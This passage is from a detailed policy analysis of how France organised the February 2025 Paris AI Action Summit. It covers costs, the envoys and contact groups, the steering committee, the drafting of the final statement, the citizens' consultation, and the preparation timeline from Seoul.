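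Other ministries ran whole events. The culture ministry ran the weekend of 8 and 9 February and published the programme on its own website, according to the French Foreign Ministry's summit page. Bouverot told the deputies that the weekend would take place at the national library's François-Mitterrand site and the Conciergerie, a former royal palace. Public institutions under the culture ministry run both venues.

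The ecology ministry held its own forum on sustainable AI on 11 February at its headquarters, the Hôtel de Roquelaure, across the river from the main summit. The forum hosted the launch of the coalition that Bouverot had announced at her hearing, and it had a separate press kit, *Lancement d’une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025).

Two more contributions came from bodies that report to the prime minister. For the first, the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, organised a crisis exercise on cyberattacks involving AI systems. It was held at Campus Cyber, a site near Paris shared by security companies and public bodies. According to the press kit, 250 to 300 people were due to take part for half a day. In its review, ANSSI (2025) counts 57 press articles and describes the turnout as exceptional. The coverage shows that the exercise drew attention to the subject,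 but it is weak evidence that participants became better at handling an attack.

The second was a set of 35 "Convergence IA" challenges from Bruno Bonnell's investment office, with more than €1 million in prizes. According to the French government's press release, the teams had results only two months after the launch, in time to present them at the Grand Palais on 10 February and at Station F the next day. Two months is very short for research, so the results were mostly demonstrations.

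This way of working let a small secretariat draw on people who already had jobs, venues and budgets, and so put on a programme it could not have run alone. It also spread the costs so widely that the state may never have added them up.

### The cost

The government does not appear to have published a budget for the summit or a total cost afterwards. The press at the time reported €109 billion in investment promises and €2.5 billion for the proposed foundation, but neither sum was for holding the meeting.

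The foreign ministry's performance report is the obvious place to look. It gives the United Nations ocean conference in Nice, four months later, a budget heading of its own. The AI summit has none, though it was also a presidential project with a special envoy. One possible reason is that a country hosting a United Nations conference has to cover specific costs under an agreement with the organisation, while the AI summit had no such agreement. Any ministry money for the AI summit is therefore inside broader headings, and these two are the most likely places for it:

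| Foreign ministry heading | Spent in 2024 | Planned for 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination of diplomatic action | €113.7 million | €134.8 million | €224.1 million |
| Economic diplomacy and attractiveness | €17.0 million | €5.0 million | €1.1 million |

Spending under the first heading was €89 million over plan, in a year when the government was cutting the non-staff budget of the programme it belongs to. This overrun does not show what the summit cost, because the heading covers a lot of diplomatic work and may also include some spending on the 2025 ocean conference and the evacuation of French citizens from Iran and Israel that year. Spending under the second heading was only €1.1 million for the whole year, so the economic diplomacy directorate's help must have consisted mainly of staff time, or of money from 2024 or another source.

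The summit's timing also makes its accounts harder to interpret. France started 2025 without a budget, after parliament brought down the Barnier government in December. A stopgap law kept existing services running, and Macron did not sign the 2025 finance law until 14 February, three days after the summit closed. The organisers therefore had good reason to commit money early. Some of the spending probably falls in 2024, so a full account would need to cover both years.

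The presidency's separate budget presumably paid for the dinner at the Élysée on 10 February. Universities, foundations and companies bore part of the cost of the wider week. For example, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris hosted the scientific conference on its campus, and third parties organised the evening events on 10 February. An estimate for the two days at the Grand Palais would therefore be much lower than one for the whole week, and any figure published later will be hard to interpret unless it is clear which of the two it covers.

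The press kit names one outside funder, the European Union's Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing, AI and digital skills across the EU. It says the programme contributed to organising the summit on 10 and 11 February, but doesn't give the amount. Outside money for a specific purpose usually enters the French budget as a *fonds de concours*, a contribution that the state may spend only on that purpose. For 2025, the foreign ministry expected about €5.3 million for its main programme from such contributions and its own earmarked receipts. If the EU money took that route and the ministry had planned for it, it was at most a few million euros. The European Commission could also have paid a French agency or an events company directly, in which case the money would not appear in that figure.

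The most sensitive unanswered question is whether companies sponsored the summit. At COP21 the government named the companies that supported the conference, including EDF and Air France, so campaigners could argue about whether large energy users and airlines should be supporting it. The AI summit's press kit presents companies as participants in the contact groups and the programme, not as sponsors. The event at the Grand Palais may have had no sponsors. But Bouverot was inviting the heads of companies whose safety promises the summit was due to review, and the organisers could easily have published a list of what those companies had paid for, or a statement that they had paid for nothing.

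Neither the national audit court nor parliament has filled these gaps so far. The court's November 2025 review of French AI policy gave figures for many programmes to the nearest €100,000, but its passage on the summit covers declarations, new initiatives and investment promises. Deputies asked Bouverot about the foundation's budget and cuts to research. A member of parliament could still put a written question on the summit's cost to the foreign minister, who in principle has two months to reply.

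Public contracts are another possible source of information on who paid for the summit. French public buyers have to publish basic data on contracts worth €40,000 or more, including the supplier and the price, and a summit of this size would have needed several for staging, catering, interpreting and security. It is hard to know whose contracts to search. Ministries often order such services under framework agreements they signed years earlier, so a payment for the summit may be recorded under the name of a ministry and a supplier, with no mention of AI.

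## What did the five thematic envoys and their contact groups do?

Five thematic envoys prepared what France would announce at the summit, while the secretariat organized the event. Each envoy led one work track under Bouverot, with a contact group of governments, companies, researchers and NGOs. The groups began work in the summer of 2024. Their job was to suggest "deliverables", meaning anything the hosts could launch, sign or publish in February.

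| Track | Envoy | Who took part | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people | A global platform, later called Current AI |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives | A network of observatories on AI at work |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries | A project to encourage innovation in the public interest |
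| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies | A review of companies' safety commitments |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | 70 partners | A map of AI governance |

The sizes come from the AI Action Summit press kit. The last column involves some judgement, because the press kit lists several products for the innovation and trust tracks without ranking them.

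The government does not appear to have published when it appointed the envoys. Tisné's group was already meeting in June, so he was probably appointed within three months of Bouverot. Verdier's group worked for seven months, which also suggests a start in June or July.

### How the groups worked

The organisers sorted proposals into three categories: science, solutions and standards. According to the French note of 26 November 2024 to the Council of the European Union, science included studies of how AI affects work or children's development, solutions included open-source tools against cyberattacks or disinformation, and standards included ways of identifying AI-generated content.

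The headings were so broad that they excluded very little, so someone had to choose among the proposals. The groups could only make suggestions, and it is not public who made the choice. By late November, eleven weeks before the opening, the selection was well advanced. The French note lists three candidates for the summit's main results: a global platform to help countries build up their AI capacity, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. Tisné and Verdier each had an item on this list. Work and culture appeared only as possible additions to the sustainability item, and trust was not among the three.

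How often the groups met is mostly unknown. The press kit describes them as "meeting regularly" but gives a figure only for the public interest AI group, which met three times. A member of the steering committee also recalled regular consultations, in *The AI Action Summit*, an account by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. Three meetings in about eight months left little time for drafting, which is hard to do in a meeting of 200 people, so the envoys and a few people around them presumably did most of the writing in between. Organisations in a contact group could comment, but probably didn't have much control over the result.

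### Were there 700 participants or 800?

The five groups had more than 700 participants according to the press kit and the Élysée note of 7 February that IEU Monitoring reposted, and more than 800 according to the French Foreign Ministry's page on the summit.

The most likely explanation is that whoever drafted the ministry's page mistakenly applied the 800 to the working groups. Bouverot wrote in her introduction to the press kit that the organisers had involved more than 700 stakeholders in the working groups and had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Growth in membership would not explain the difference well, because the ministry's text seems to be older than the press kit, and an older count should be lower. The ministry first published the page on 22 January 2025, and it gives the steering committee about 30 countries and institutions, compared with about 40 in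 the press kit.

The press kit counts people in one group, representatives in another, and organisations or partners in the rest, so the group sizes don't give a reliable total. They add up to roughly 560, which could reach 700 if some organisations sent several people. Some participants may also be counted more than once, since India, for example, belonged to all five groups.

### Future of work

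Sana de Courcelles had the smallest group and one of the most specific tasks. The press kit identifies the envoys by track, not by employer, and her post at the time is harder to establish than the other four envoys' posts. Her group brought together governments, international employers' and workers' organisations, researchers and businesses. AFNU's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025) adds that the governments came from five continents.

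The group's main idea was a network through which bodies already studying AI in the workplace could share their findings. It also wanted employers and other organisations to make commitments on responsible AI at the summit. The network was practical for a group of 40 because these bodies could join without waiting for a new institution or a large budget.

The French Ministry of Labour held a separate conference on the subject that February. Its *L'IA et l'avenir du travail* (2025) lists a half-hour panel with at least five speakers, including the French labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, and the heads of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Organisation of Employers. Brazil's labour minister and a vice-president of the European Commission took part by video. Each speaker had about six minutes, so the panel was better suited to showing support than to resolving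 issues.

The network outlasted the summit. A conference programme by Arborus (2026), a French organisation that promotes equality at work, lists a session a year later on what the observatories had done and found. An ILO official was to report on the network's first year, and an official from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was to chair. By then, international organisations seem to have been doing much of the work to keep the network going. The programme suggests that the network had something to report, but it doesn't show that governments or employers were using it.

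### Innovation and culture

Roxanne Varza is the director of Station F, the start-up campus where Bouverot gave her December 2024 interview. She previously ran Microsoft's start-up programmes in France. Station F's founder, the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, has also backed the French AI company Mistral and the French AI research laboratory Kyutai. Station F hosted the summit's Business Day on 11 February, for which AFNU gives an expected attendance of 3,000. The campus was an obvious venue, but Varza's employer benefited from the publicity, much as the ENS did under Bouverot.

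Her track, the broadest of the five, covered business use of AI, data centres, copyright, journalism and the environment. Someone who worked with start-ups was therefore in charge of copyright, on which start-ups and artists often disagree because AI developers want material to train their systems and artists want to be paid for it. The press kit said only that the summit should reassert the importance of copyright and of paying creators.

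According to the press kit, the work "identified the needs and viewpoints" of 150 organisations, so some may have answered questions without joining the group. The figure may also describe the environmental work more than the work on culture or business, because it follows a sentence about sustainable AI and the press kit credits the International Energy Agency, among others, with helping.

The planned innovation project was meant to spread AI to more languages, countries and industries and make it easier for small firms to use. None of the main announcements clearly matches that description as a separate launch. Current AI took on linguistic diversity and open tools, so the organisers may have merged the two projects. The environmental work had a clearer result, the coalition for sustainable AI, which France led with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union.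 *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, reports that the coalition had 91 members, including 37 technology companies. It is unclear how much Varza's group contributed.

### Trust in AI

Guillaume Poupard has a doctorate in cryptology and ran the cybersecurity agency ANSSI from 2014 to 2022. The Paris Peace Forum's speaker profile, *Guillaume Poupard*, says he became deputy managing director of Docaposte in January 2023, responsible for its AI, cybersecurity and cloud technology. Docaposte is the digital arm of the publicly owned French postal group, La Poste, but sells its services commercially. Poupard was therefore reviewing AI companies' promises while working for a company that sold AI, though the conflict was fairly mild because Docaposte was not one of the sixteen companies that had made commitments in Seoul.

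On 11 November 2024, Poupard moderated an early public discussion of the review, a 90-minute round table at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Its title described it as a "first assessment" of companies' voluntary commitments. Three months later, the press kit still described the summit as an opportunity to take stock of them. Safety had its own track, but the organisers removed panels on it from the official programme, according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a consultancy's analysis.

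More is known about the track's cybersecurity work, most of which ANSSI did. The agency wrote an analysis of the risks to AI systems after consulting public and private organisations. Nineteen international partners and five French public bodies, including the data protection authority, co-signed it. ANSSI presented the document on 7 February at the scientific conference outside Paris. Nearly 250 people took part in its crisis exercise on 11 February, according to the French government's press release of 12 February. The heads of partner agencies also met during the week.

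All of this took place outside the Grand Palais. ANSSI had its own staff and foreign contacts, and it could publish without the agreement of the hundred or so organisations in the contact group. Poupard had run the agency for eight years. That history must have made the cooperation easier, but it also makes the group's own contribution hard to identify.

### Global governance

Henri Verdier, the ambassador for digital affairs and a former head of the French state's central digital department, co-chaired his group with Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's electronics and IT ministry. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* is the fullest public account of any group's work.

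They list 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. That makes 52 members, while the press kit lists 70 partners. The higher figure may include organisations that the group only consulted, or count several departments of the same government separately. By the co-chairs' count, states made up more than half the members, compared with only about a fifth of Poupard's group.

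Singh and Verdier asked the group to agree on what needed governing before discussing who should govern it. Members mapped issues, gaps and overlaps. The co-chairs said from the start that "governance" could mean a code of conduct, a voluntary promise or a technical standard as well as a law. This was a sensible way to keep governments that disliked regulation in the discussion, but it also postponed the hardest arguments. The co-chairs called the exchanges on how to make countries' standards and policies compatible "inconclusive". They thought the range of issues required a governance system, but acknowledged that the group had not properly debated the point.

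The group then compiled a review of what international organisations and others were already doing, based on their own accounts. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check the claims. They made it available to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

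The second reason was probably more important. With time and staff, a group that included 29 governments could have checked a lot. But other governments might have objected if a French-led group had publicly corrected an international organisation's account of its own work. The published statement carries only the co-chairs' names, so it is weak evidence of what the other members accepted.

### From contact group to Current AI

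Martin Tisné became chief executive of the AI Collaborative in November 2023, after serving as vice-president of another philanthropic organisation, Luminate, according to his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank. Both organisations come from the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tisné kept the job while he was an envoy, and the AI Collaborative became one of the main funders of the project his group was preparing.

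The project began as a very general aim. The AI Action Summit's charter for side events, which the organisers wrote while they were still inviting applications, referred to building "open public ecosystems and infrastructures" for AI. It mentioned public access to data, computing power and talent, but not a new organisation or a budget.

From June, Tisné's contact group discussed how to do this, alongside wider consultations with, according to the press kit, dozens of countries and hundreds of businesses and civil society organisations. In the French note of 26 November, the aim had become "an innovative global platform", which the press kit said could serve as an incubator for projects in the public interest. By the time of the press kit, Bouverot was calling it a foundation. AFNU quotes her 2025 target of €500 million, out of a total of €2.5 billion. The change of name was significant because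 a foundation needs donors and people to decide who gets the money, whereas a platform can be just a website or a forum.

On 9 February, ten entrepreneurs and investors published an open letter calling for "new global public goods in AI", as Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*. The signatories wanted accessible datasets, smaller open models and more research on AI's effects on society, all of which fitted the foundation's plans. They also wrote that "society must be in charge", and Tisné's statement in the press kit similarly says that "society must remain in control". The similar wording suggests, but does not prove, that he or his colleagues were involved in the letter. The launch two days later already had well-known supporters from the industry.

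On 11 February, Current AI announced initial funding of $400 million in *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The announcement listed seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative and three other American foundations. At the exchange rate of the time, $400 million was a little over three-quarters of Bouverot's target for the year. The announcement did not break the sum down by donor or separate money received from money promised, so it does not show whether governments were providing half, as Bouverot had planned.

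France was the only government among the core partners. Eight others appeared with it on a separate list of country partners, and the number varies in other accounts:

| Source | Governments supporting Current AI |
|---|---|
| Current AI | Nine, including France |
| French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs | Ten signatories of a charter, including India |
| Euronews | Eleven |

India is not on Current AI's list but may have joined late, which would explain the count of ten in a memo on the summit's results by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. The memo also gives the funding as 400 million euros instead of dollars. The count of eleven in Euronews (2025) is harder to explain. The article names Slovakia as a supporter where Current AI names Slovenia, so its list may have been garbled. In any case, a government could sign the charter to show support without paying anything.

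Even on launch day, the people behind Current AI described it in different ways. According to Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Tisné said that data, not computing power, was holding back AI in the public interest. That would explain why computing power had faded from Bouverot's account of the project since July. But in the announcement, Macron still promised partners access to computing power. He also presented the global foundation partly as French industrial policy, saying it would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe".

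The summit declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) mentions "concrete actions" to advance the public interest. According to techUK, it refers to Current AI as the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". That name is close to the press kit's wording, so the negotiators seem to have kept the working title after the founders had chosen a new one.

Tisné, who had led the consultation and run one of the funders, afterwards became chair of Current AI's board. This gave the project someone to look after it once the contact groups had finished, which many summit announcements lack. But Tisné was also the person best placed to tell the French government that a new foundation was unnecessary, and he already worked for an organisation that wanted to fund one. The group's 200 members could have raised the same doubt, but it is not public whether any did, or which of their suggestions Tisné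 adopted.

### Where the envoys came from

Verdier came from the state, Varza from the technology sector and Tisné from philanthropy. Poupard was between the first two, having spent most of his career in government before moving to a publicly owned technology business. De Courcelles is difficult to place. Her track worked closely with the ILO and other international bodies, but she did not necessarily come from one.

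None of the four envoys whose jobs are known worked for a large AI developer, a trade union or a campaigning organisation. Like Bouverot, they knew people in both government and business. This suggests that the Élysée wanted envoys who could bring in partners and money from outside the state, and it got some of both.

The mix is a poor guide to who had influence. Verdier was the only serving diplomat of the four, and his group had the most governments, yet it finished with a review that it could not publish. Tisné held no public office besides his role as envoy, but his track produced the summit's largest new organisation. He had access to donors and could go ahead with the governments that were willing, whereas Verdier needed agreement among countries that wanted different things.

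Poupard's work with ANSSI suggests that a former job could also matter as much as a current one. He soon returned to an official role. On 12 June 2025 the government announced a new national advisory council on AI and digital technology, co-chaired by Poupard and Bouverot, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*.

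## What say did other governments, companies and citizens have?

France consulted widely before the summit but kept most of the decisions for itself. Some 40 countries and international institutions sat on a steering committee, which advised the contact groups. India co-chaired the summit with France. Companies, campaigners and members of the public could suggest events, projects and ideas. None of this seems to have given anyone outside France a vote on the programme. Foreign governments had full control over only one decision, whether to sign the final statement.

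### The steering committee

The committee met five times, according to the AI Action Summit press kit, and its task was to give "high-level guidelines" to the five contact groups. It also included people from universities, companies and civil society. The organisers published lists of the contact groups' members, but they do not appear to have published a list of the committee's members or the dates and minutes of its meetings.

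A few members are known. India had a seat, and the European Commission and EU member states took part. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the country as a member. Among non-state members, only Partnership on AI has clearly described its role. It is not public which companies had seats, or whether any of them developed advanced AI.

The Australian department wrote that the committee and working groups "led the summit outcomes". The member from Partnership on AI described a looser arrangement, in which the organisers asked for "a broad range of advice" and Bouverot led the committee. France described a still weaker role for the committee in a November 2024 note to its EU partners, where it said that Bouverot "regularly updates" the committee. That wording suggests the committee was there more to be informed than to make decisions. The stronger wording about guidelines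 dates from February, when the organisers were presenting the summit as unusually inclusive.

The format also limited what the committee could do. If 40 delegations each spoke for three minutes, they would take two hours, before any non-state members had spoken. Five such meetings would have given members enough time to raise objections and hear about French plans early, but not to work through the details of five tracks.

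Outside the committee, Australia also worked on Poupard's trust track, joined the network of observatories on AI at work and co-chaired official side events with Malaysia. Its National AI Centre held a conference in October 2024 that the French organisers recognised as part of the build-up to the summit. A country could probably have done most of this without a seat on the committee.

### India as co-chair

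India was on the steering committee and in all five contact groups, and Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, co-chaired the governance group with Verdier. No other foreign country is known to have had as large a role.

France probably announced India as co-chair of the whole summit in December 2024 or January 2025, though the two governments may have agreed on it earlier in private. France's November note describes the summit's hosts, envoys and programme without mentioning India. By 30 January, a draft of the final statement had "Co-chaired by France and India" at the top. A French Foreign Ministry page first published on 22 January also names India as co-chair, but the ministry has updated it since.

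By late November the contact groups had been working for about five months, and France had already picked its three candidates for the main results. If India became co-chair after that, it was too late to affect the summit's basic design. Its earlier influence would have come through the groups, especially the one Singh co-chaired.

Although India was co-chair, Bouverot, the secretariat and the French ministries kept control of the organisation. India could presumably object to a speaker or a sentence and expect Macron's advisers to listen, but no Indian official is known to have worked in the secretariat.

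The arrangement still suited both governments. The organisers complained in the press kit that 119 countries took no part in any of the main international AI initiatives, and a co-chair from outside the wealthy West made their promise of inclusion more credible. India got equal billing with France, and at the end of the summit it announced that it would host the next one. The version of the statement that EU governments received on 7 February lists a summit in Kigali and a forum in Thailand among forthcoming events, but no Indian summit. The hosts may have agreed on the Indian summit too late to include it, or left it out so that it could be announced later.

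### Who wrote the final statement

The names of the people who drafted the statement are not public. French officials presumably wrote most of it, since they ran the preparations and were handling the disagreements just before the summit. The clearest view of the procedure comes from Brussels, because the European Commission needed the member states' permission to endorse the text for the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives most of the dates:

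| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission told member states that it wanted to take part and endorse the summit's statements |
| 2 December | EU ministers authorised it to negotiate |
| 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | National officials discussed drafts and could send written comments |
| 4 February | The Commission submitted the final version |
| 7 February | The Council's secretariat circulated it again with a small change to the title |

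Employment and social affairs ministers gave the authorisation. EU ministers meeting on any subject can approve business that is already agreed, so this suggests that nobody found the authorisation controversial. Four days later, France presented its plans for the summit to telecommunications ministers. Its note, the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024), was for "any other business", a heading governments use to inform one another rather than to take decisions.

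EU member states had some influence on the text. According to the Council of the European Union, the final version took account of their comments. But the main content was fixed by the end of January. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced the 30 January draft in full. That draft is almost identical to the version in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which EU governments received on 7 February, and both contain the same typing error, "though" for "through".

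The January draft and the February version differ mainly in one sentence. In the draft, the signatories only took note of discussions on AI governance in other international bodies. The February version instead refers to work on a map of AI governance, which Verdier and Singh's group produced. It also has a footnote limiting the statement to civilian uses of AI. The footnote is attached to the title, so it may be the small change that the Council's secretariat mentioned.

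The timetable gave the new American administration little time to have a say. EU officials discussed their first draft six days before Trump took office on 20 January. The Commission had its final version on 4 February, the day before Bouverot told French deputies that the declaration should reflect a consensus.

Other governments may not have considered the summit text final. On the last morning, Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025) mentioned reports that Britain and the United States would not sign it as it stood, and neither country signed.

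Each government decided for itself whether to sign the statement, and there is no sign that the steering committee had to approve it. Committee members had no more formal power than other countries, and no government could block the text for everyone else. At a United Nations climate conference, where decisions need consensus, a few determined countries can hold up an agreement. In Paris, a government that disliked the wording could ask for changes or decline to sign. This made it easier to produce a statement but gave the organisers less reason to satisfy any one country.

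Earlier agreements between governments did not bind the drafters. Transformer pointed out that the draft did not mention the thresholds for severe risk that governments had promised in Seoul to work on.

The version of the summit statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website begins in the name of participants from over 100 countries, including companies, researchers and civil society. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) puts the number of endorsers at 64, all of them countries or international organisations. There is no record of anyone asking companies or civil society groups to approve the statement.

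### Events, projects and challenges

People without a seat in a contact group or on the committee could contribute in several other ways:

| Channel | Organiser | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society meetings | The summit team | Five meetings, more than 500 organisations |
| Road to the Summit | Outside partners | About 100 events |
| Call for public interest AI projects | Paris Peace Forum | Some 50 projects selected |
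| "Convergence IA" challenges | France 2030 investment office | 35 challenges selected |
| "AI for Efficiency", a call for examples of successful AI use | French government | No figure published |
| Citizens' consultation | Make.org and four partners | 11,661 participants |

The Road to the Summit was a label for events organised by others, which let France advertise activity on several continents without running it. According to the foreign ministry's memo, more than 800 researchers, entrepreneurs and creators contributed to nearly 100 events before and alongside the summit. That is about eight per event, so the figure probably covers speakers rather than audiences. The organisers do not appear to have published a summary of what these events recommended.

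The Paris Peace Forum's call for projects offered a more definite reward: France planned to exhibit the selected projects in a "solutions space" on 10 February. They were meant to show how AI could help with the United Nations' development goals, such as better health and education. Their owners had no particular role in deciding what the summit should do about public interest AI.

Applications for "Convergence IA" opened on 25 November 2024 and closed on 5 December, and the committee met to choose the winners the next day. The French government's press release about the launch is dated 29 November, so anyone who first heard of the scheme from it had less than a week to apply. Projects already under way and products already on the market could enter. An entry had to meet only one of four criteria: international reach, originality, economic or social value, or an ability to bring the right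 people together.

These rules favoured organisations with something ready to show. According to the French government's list of winners, the challenges took place in eleven countries, including Ethiopia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and India. They ranged from detecting wheat disease to developing an artificial retina. Several came from French public bodies, including the state's digital department. One project, a score for the energy use of AI models, appears twice under different organisers.

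The list also includes some work on the risks of advanced AI, though the subject was far from central to the wider programme. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, had a challenge on whether the most powerful models can manipulate people. PRISM Eval, a French company, proposed a ranking based on attempts to make models misbehave.

### Companies and civil society

Companies had more ways to take part than most other groups. They belonged to the contact groups, ran challenges, submitted examples to "AI for Efficiency" and had their own day at Station F. According to the organisers' press kit, the efficiency scheme was meant to reassure other companies so that they would adopt AI, which is closer to marketing than to consultation.

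The foreign ministry's memo counts 468 business leaders at the summit and 500 representatives of civil society organisations. The civil society figure may not refer to the summit itself, so the apparent balance between the two groups is uncertain. The figure is suspiciously close to the number of organisations at the five meetings beforehand, and the memo does not explain who is included.

Access Now, a digital rights group that attended, complained in *AI Action Summit* that the organisers had invited only a few civil society organisations to the official event, especially from poorer countries, and had given priority to speakers from technology companies. Access Now is one participant with its own agenda, but without a published guest list the organisers cannot easily show that it was wrong. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported a more favourable consensus that the summit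 had made more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that these would win.

### The citizens' consultation

Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations, asked the public one question: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Its partners were the French Digital Council (a government advisory body), the AI & Society Institute, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and a technology policy centre at Sciences Po university. Make.org's project page lists the IT services company Capgemini and the insurer AXA as supporters.

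The consultation opened in mid-September 2024 and closed on 4 November, a week later than planned. Participants could submit a short proposal or vote for, against or neutral on other people's proposals. Make.org's final report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), lists 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. The company's results page gives 649 proposals, with no explanation for the difference.

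Make.org accepted 502 of the proposals and sorted them by their votes. It classed a proposal as popular if more than 63 percent of votes were in favour, and as controversial if less than 55 percent were in favour and more than 20 percent against. Staff then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. This grouping required judgement, so the wording of the ideas is partly the company's.

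The most popular ones on Make.org's results page were about control:

| Idea | In favour |
|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and define its role in society | 86% |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance | 85% |
| Use AI to safeguard democracies | 84% |
| Strengthen laws on the use of AI | 81% |

Participants were much less sure about using AI more. They split evenly, at 43 percent on each side, on a proposal to simplify all administrative procedures with AI. On training secondary school teachers to use AI in lessons, 40 percent were in favour and 42 percent against. More supported than opposed a proposal to stop using AI altogether, by 49 percent to 39. The most awkward result for the organisers was that 53 percent voted against building confidence in AI and making it "an ethical tool at everyone's service", a proposal that resembled the summit's own message.

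The results are a poor measure of French or world opinion, and better evidence of what worried people who cared enough to take part. Participants were self-selected, and people under 45 cast 29 percent of the votes although they make up 42 percent of the population that Make.org used for comparison. The comparison figures came from the French statistics office, so most participants were probably in France.

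The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Its report, *Citizens and Experts Unite*, described support for a public report card on AI companies' promises, clear thresholds for oversight, an international task force on disruption to jobs, and mandatory efficiency standards. These proposals were more specific than most of the citizens' ideas and easier to compare with what the summit did.

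### Did the consultation change anything?

The organisers had promised participants that they would analyse the proposals and present them to the summit's working groups, but not that the groups would adopt any of them or reply.

The best evidence that the consultation influenced the draft statement concerns energy. The draft welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency. Nick Moës, who ran The Future Society, told Transformer that this was an "important step forward" and matched recommendations from the consultation. But Moës had an interest in showing that the consultation had mattered, and the match does not prove that it led to the observatory. The environmental track already had help from the energy agency, and sustainable AI was among France's three candidates for the main results on 26 November, five days after the date on Make.org's report.

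Other matches are weaker. The experts' report card resembled Poupard's planned review of company promises, but Bouverot had announced that review in July, before the consultation opened. The February version of the statement did no more than "note" those promises, and it contained no oversight thresholds or mandatory efficiency standards.

The summit went against the citizens' most popular idea. The proposals behind it included keeping AI under human control and preventing a possible loss of control. The official agenda left out that risk. Many of the citizens who took part also wanted stronger laws, whereas governments signed a non-binding statement. The organisers could reasonably have decided that a self-selected online vote should not set the agenda, but they do not seem to have explained this to the participants.

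A Sciences Po representative was due to present the results publicly on 7 February, three days after the Commission had submitted the final statement. The presentation was scheduled at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, which advises the French government, according to the council's programme. Another speaker that morning was a citizen the council had chosen by lot for its own work on AI, a method that avoids some of the problems of an open online vote.

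Neither the Élysée nor the contact groups appear to have published a response to the 502 accepted proposals, so participants had no way to find out what happened to theirs.

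## How did the preparations run from Seoul to February 2025?

The organisers had almost nine months between the Seoul summit and the Paris summit. France had three prime ministers in that time, and the American presidency changed hands three weeks before the Paris summit opened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2024 | Macron dissolves the National Assembly |
| 16 July | Gabriel Attal's government resigns and stays on as caretaker |
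| 19 July | Bouverot describes the plan for an "AI Action Summit" |
| 21 September | Michel Barnier's government takes office, with Clara Chappaz as junior minister for AI |
| 5 November | Donald Trump wins the American election |
| 4 December | Deputies vote Barnier out |
| 23 December | François Bayrou's government takes office and Chappaz moves to the economy ministry |
| 20 and 21 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model; Trump announces Stargate |
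| 9 February | Macron announces €109 billion of investment |
| 10 February | The summit opens |

### The plan of July 2024

Macron called the snap election less than three weeks after Seoul. No party or alliance won a majority in the voting on 30 June and 7 July, and Macron waited until after the Olympics to choose a new prime minister. Until then, Attal's ministers could keep existing services running but were not supposed to start major new policies.

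The summit needed neither new laws nor a majority in parliament, so the contact groups still began work that summer and Bouverot made her July trips abroad. The invitation came from Macron, whose term ran until 2027, though the officials she met might well have wondered who would be governing France in February.

By 19 July she could describe a plan very similar to the final summit. She told the Washington AI Network that companies, investors, researchers, artists and civil society would meet on 10 February and heads of state on 11 February, after a weekend of events in Paris on AI and creation. The organisers kept those two dates but later added two scientific days before the weekend and a business day at Station F alongside the leaders' session, which extended the programme to nearly a week.

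Bouverot was also using the new name by then, though usage still varied. Her host, Tammy Haddad, called the event both a "safety" summit and an "action" summit while introducing her. Officials wrote "safety" in the Ministère de l'économie's order of 18 July, probably because they were copying the secretariat's original name rather than resisting a new one. In October, Global Government Forum's *France appoints first AI minister* (2024) used neither word and called the event the "International AI Summit".

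France dropped "safety" before Trump won the US election, so it was not trying to suit his administration. Bouverot was explaining the change almost four months before the election, and six months before DeepSeek and Stargate made competition the main story. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had also published its analysis of France's shift away from frontier risks by the end of that July. Later events may still have strengthened France's choice.

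### A minister for AI

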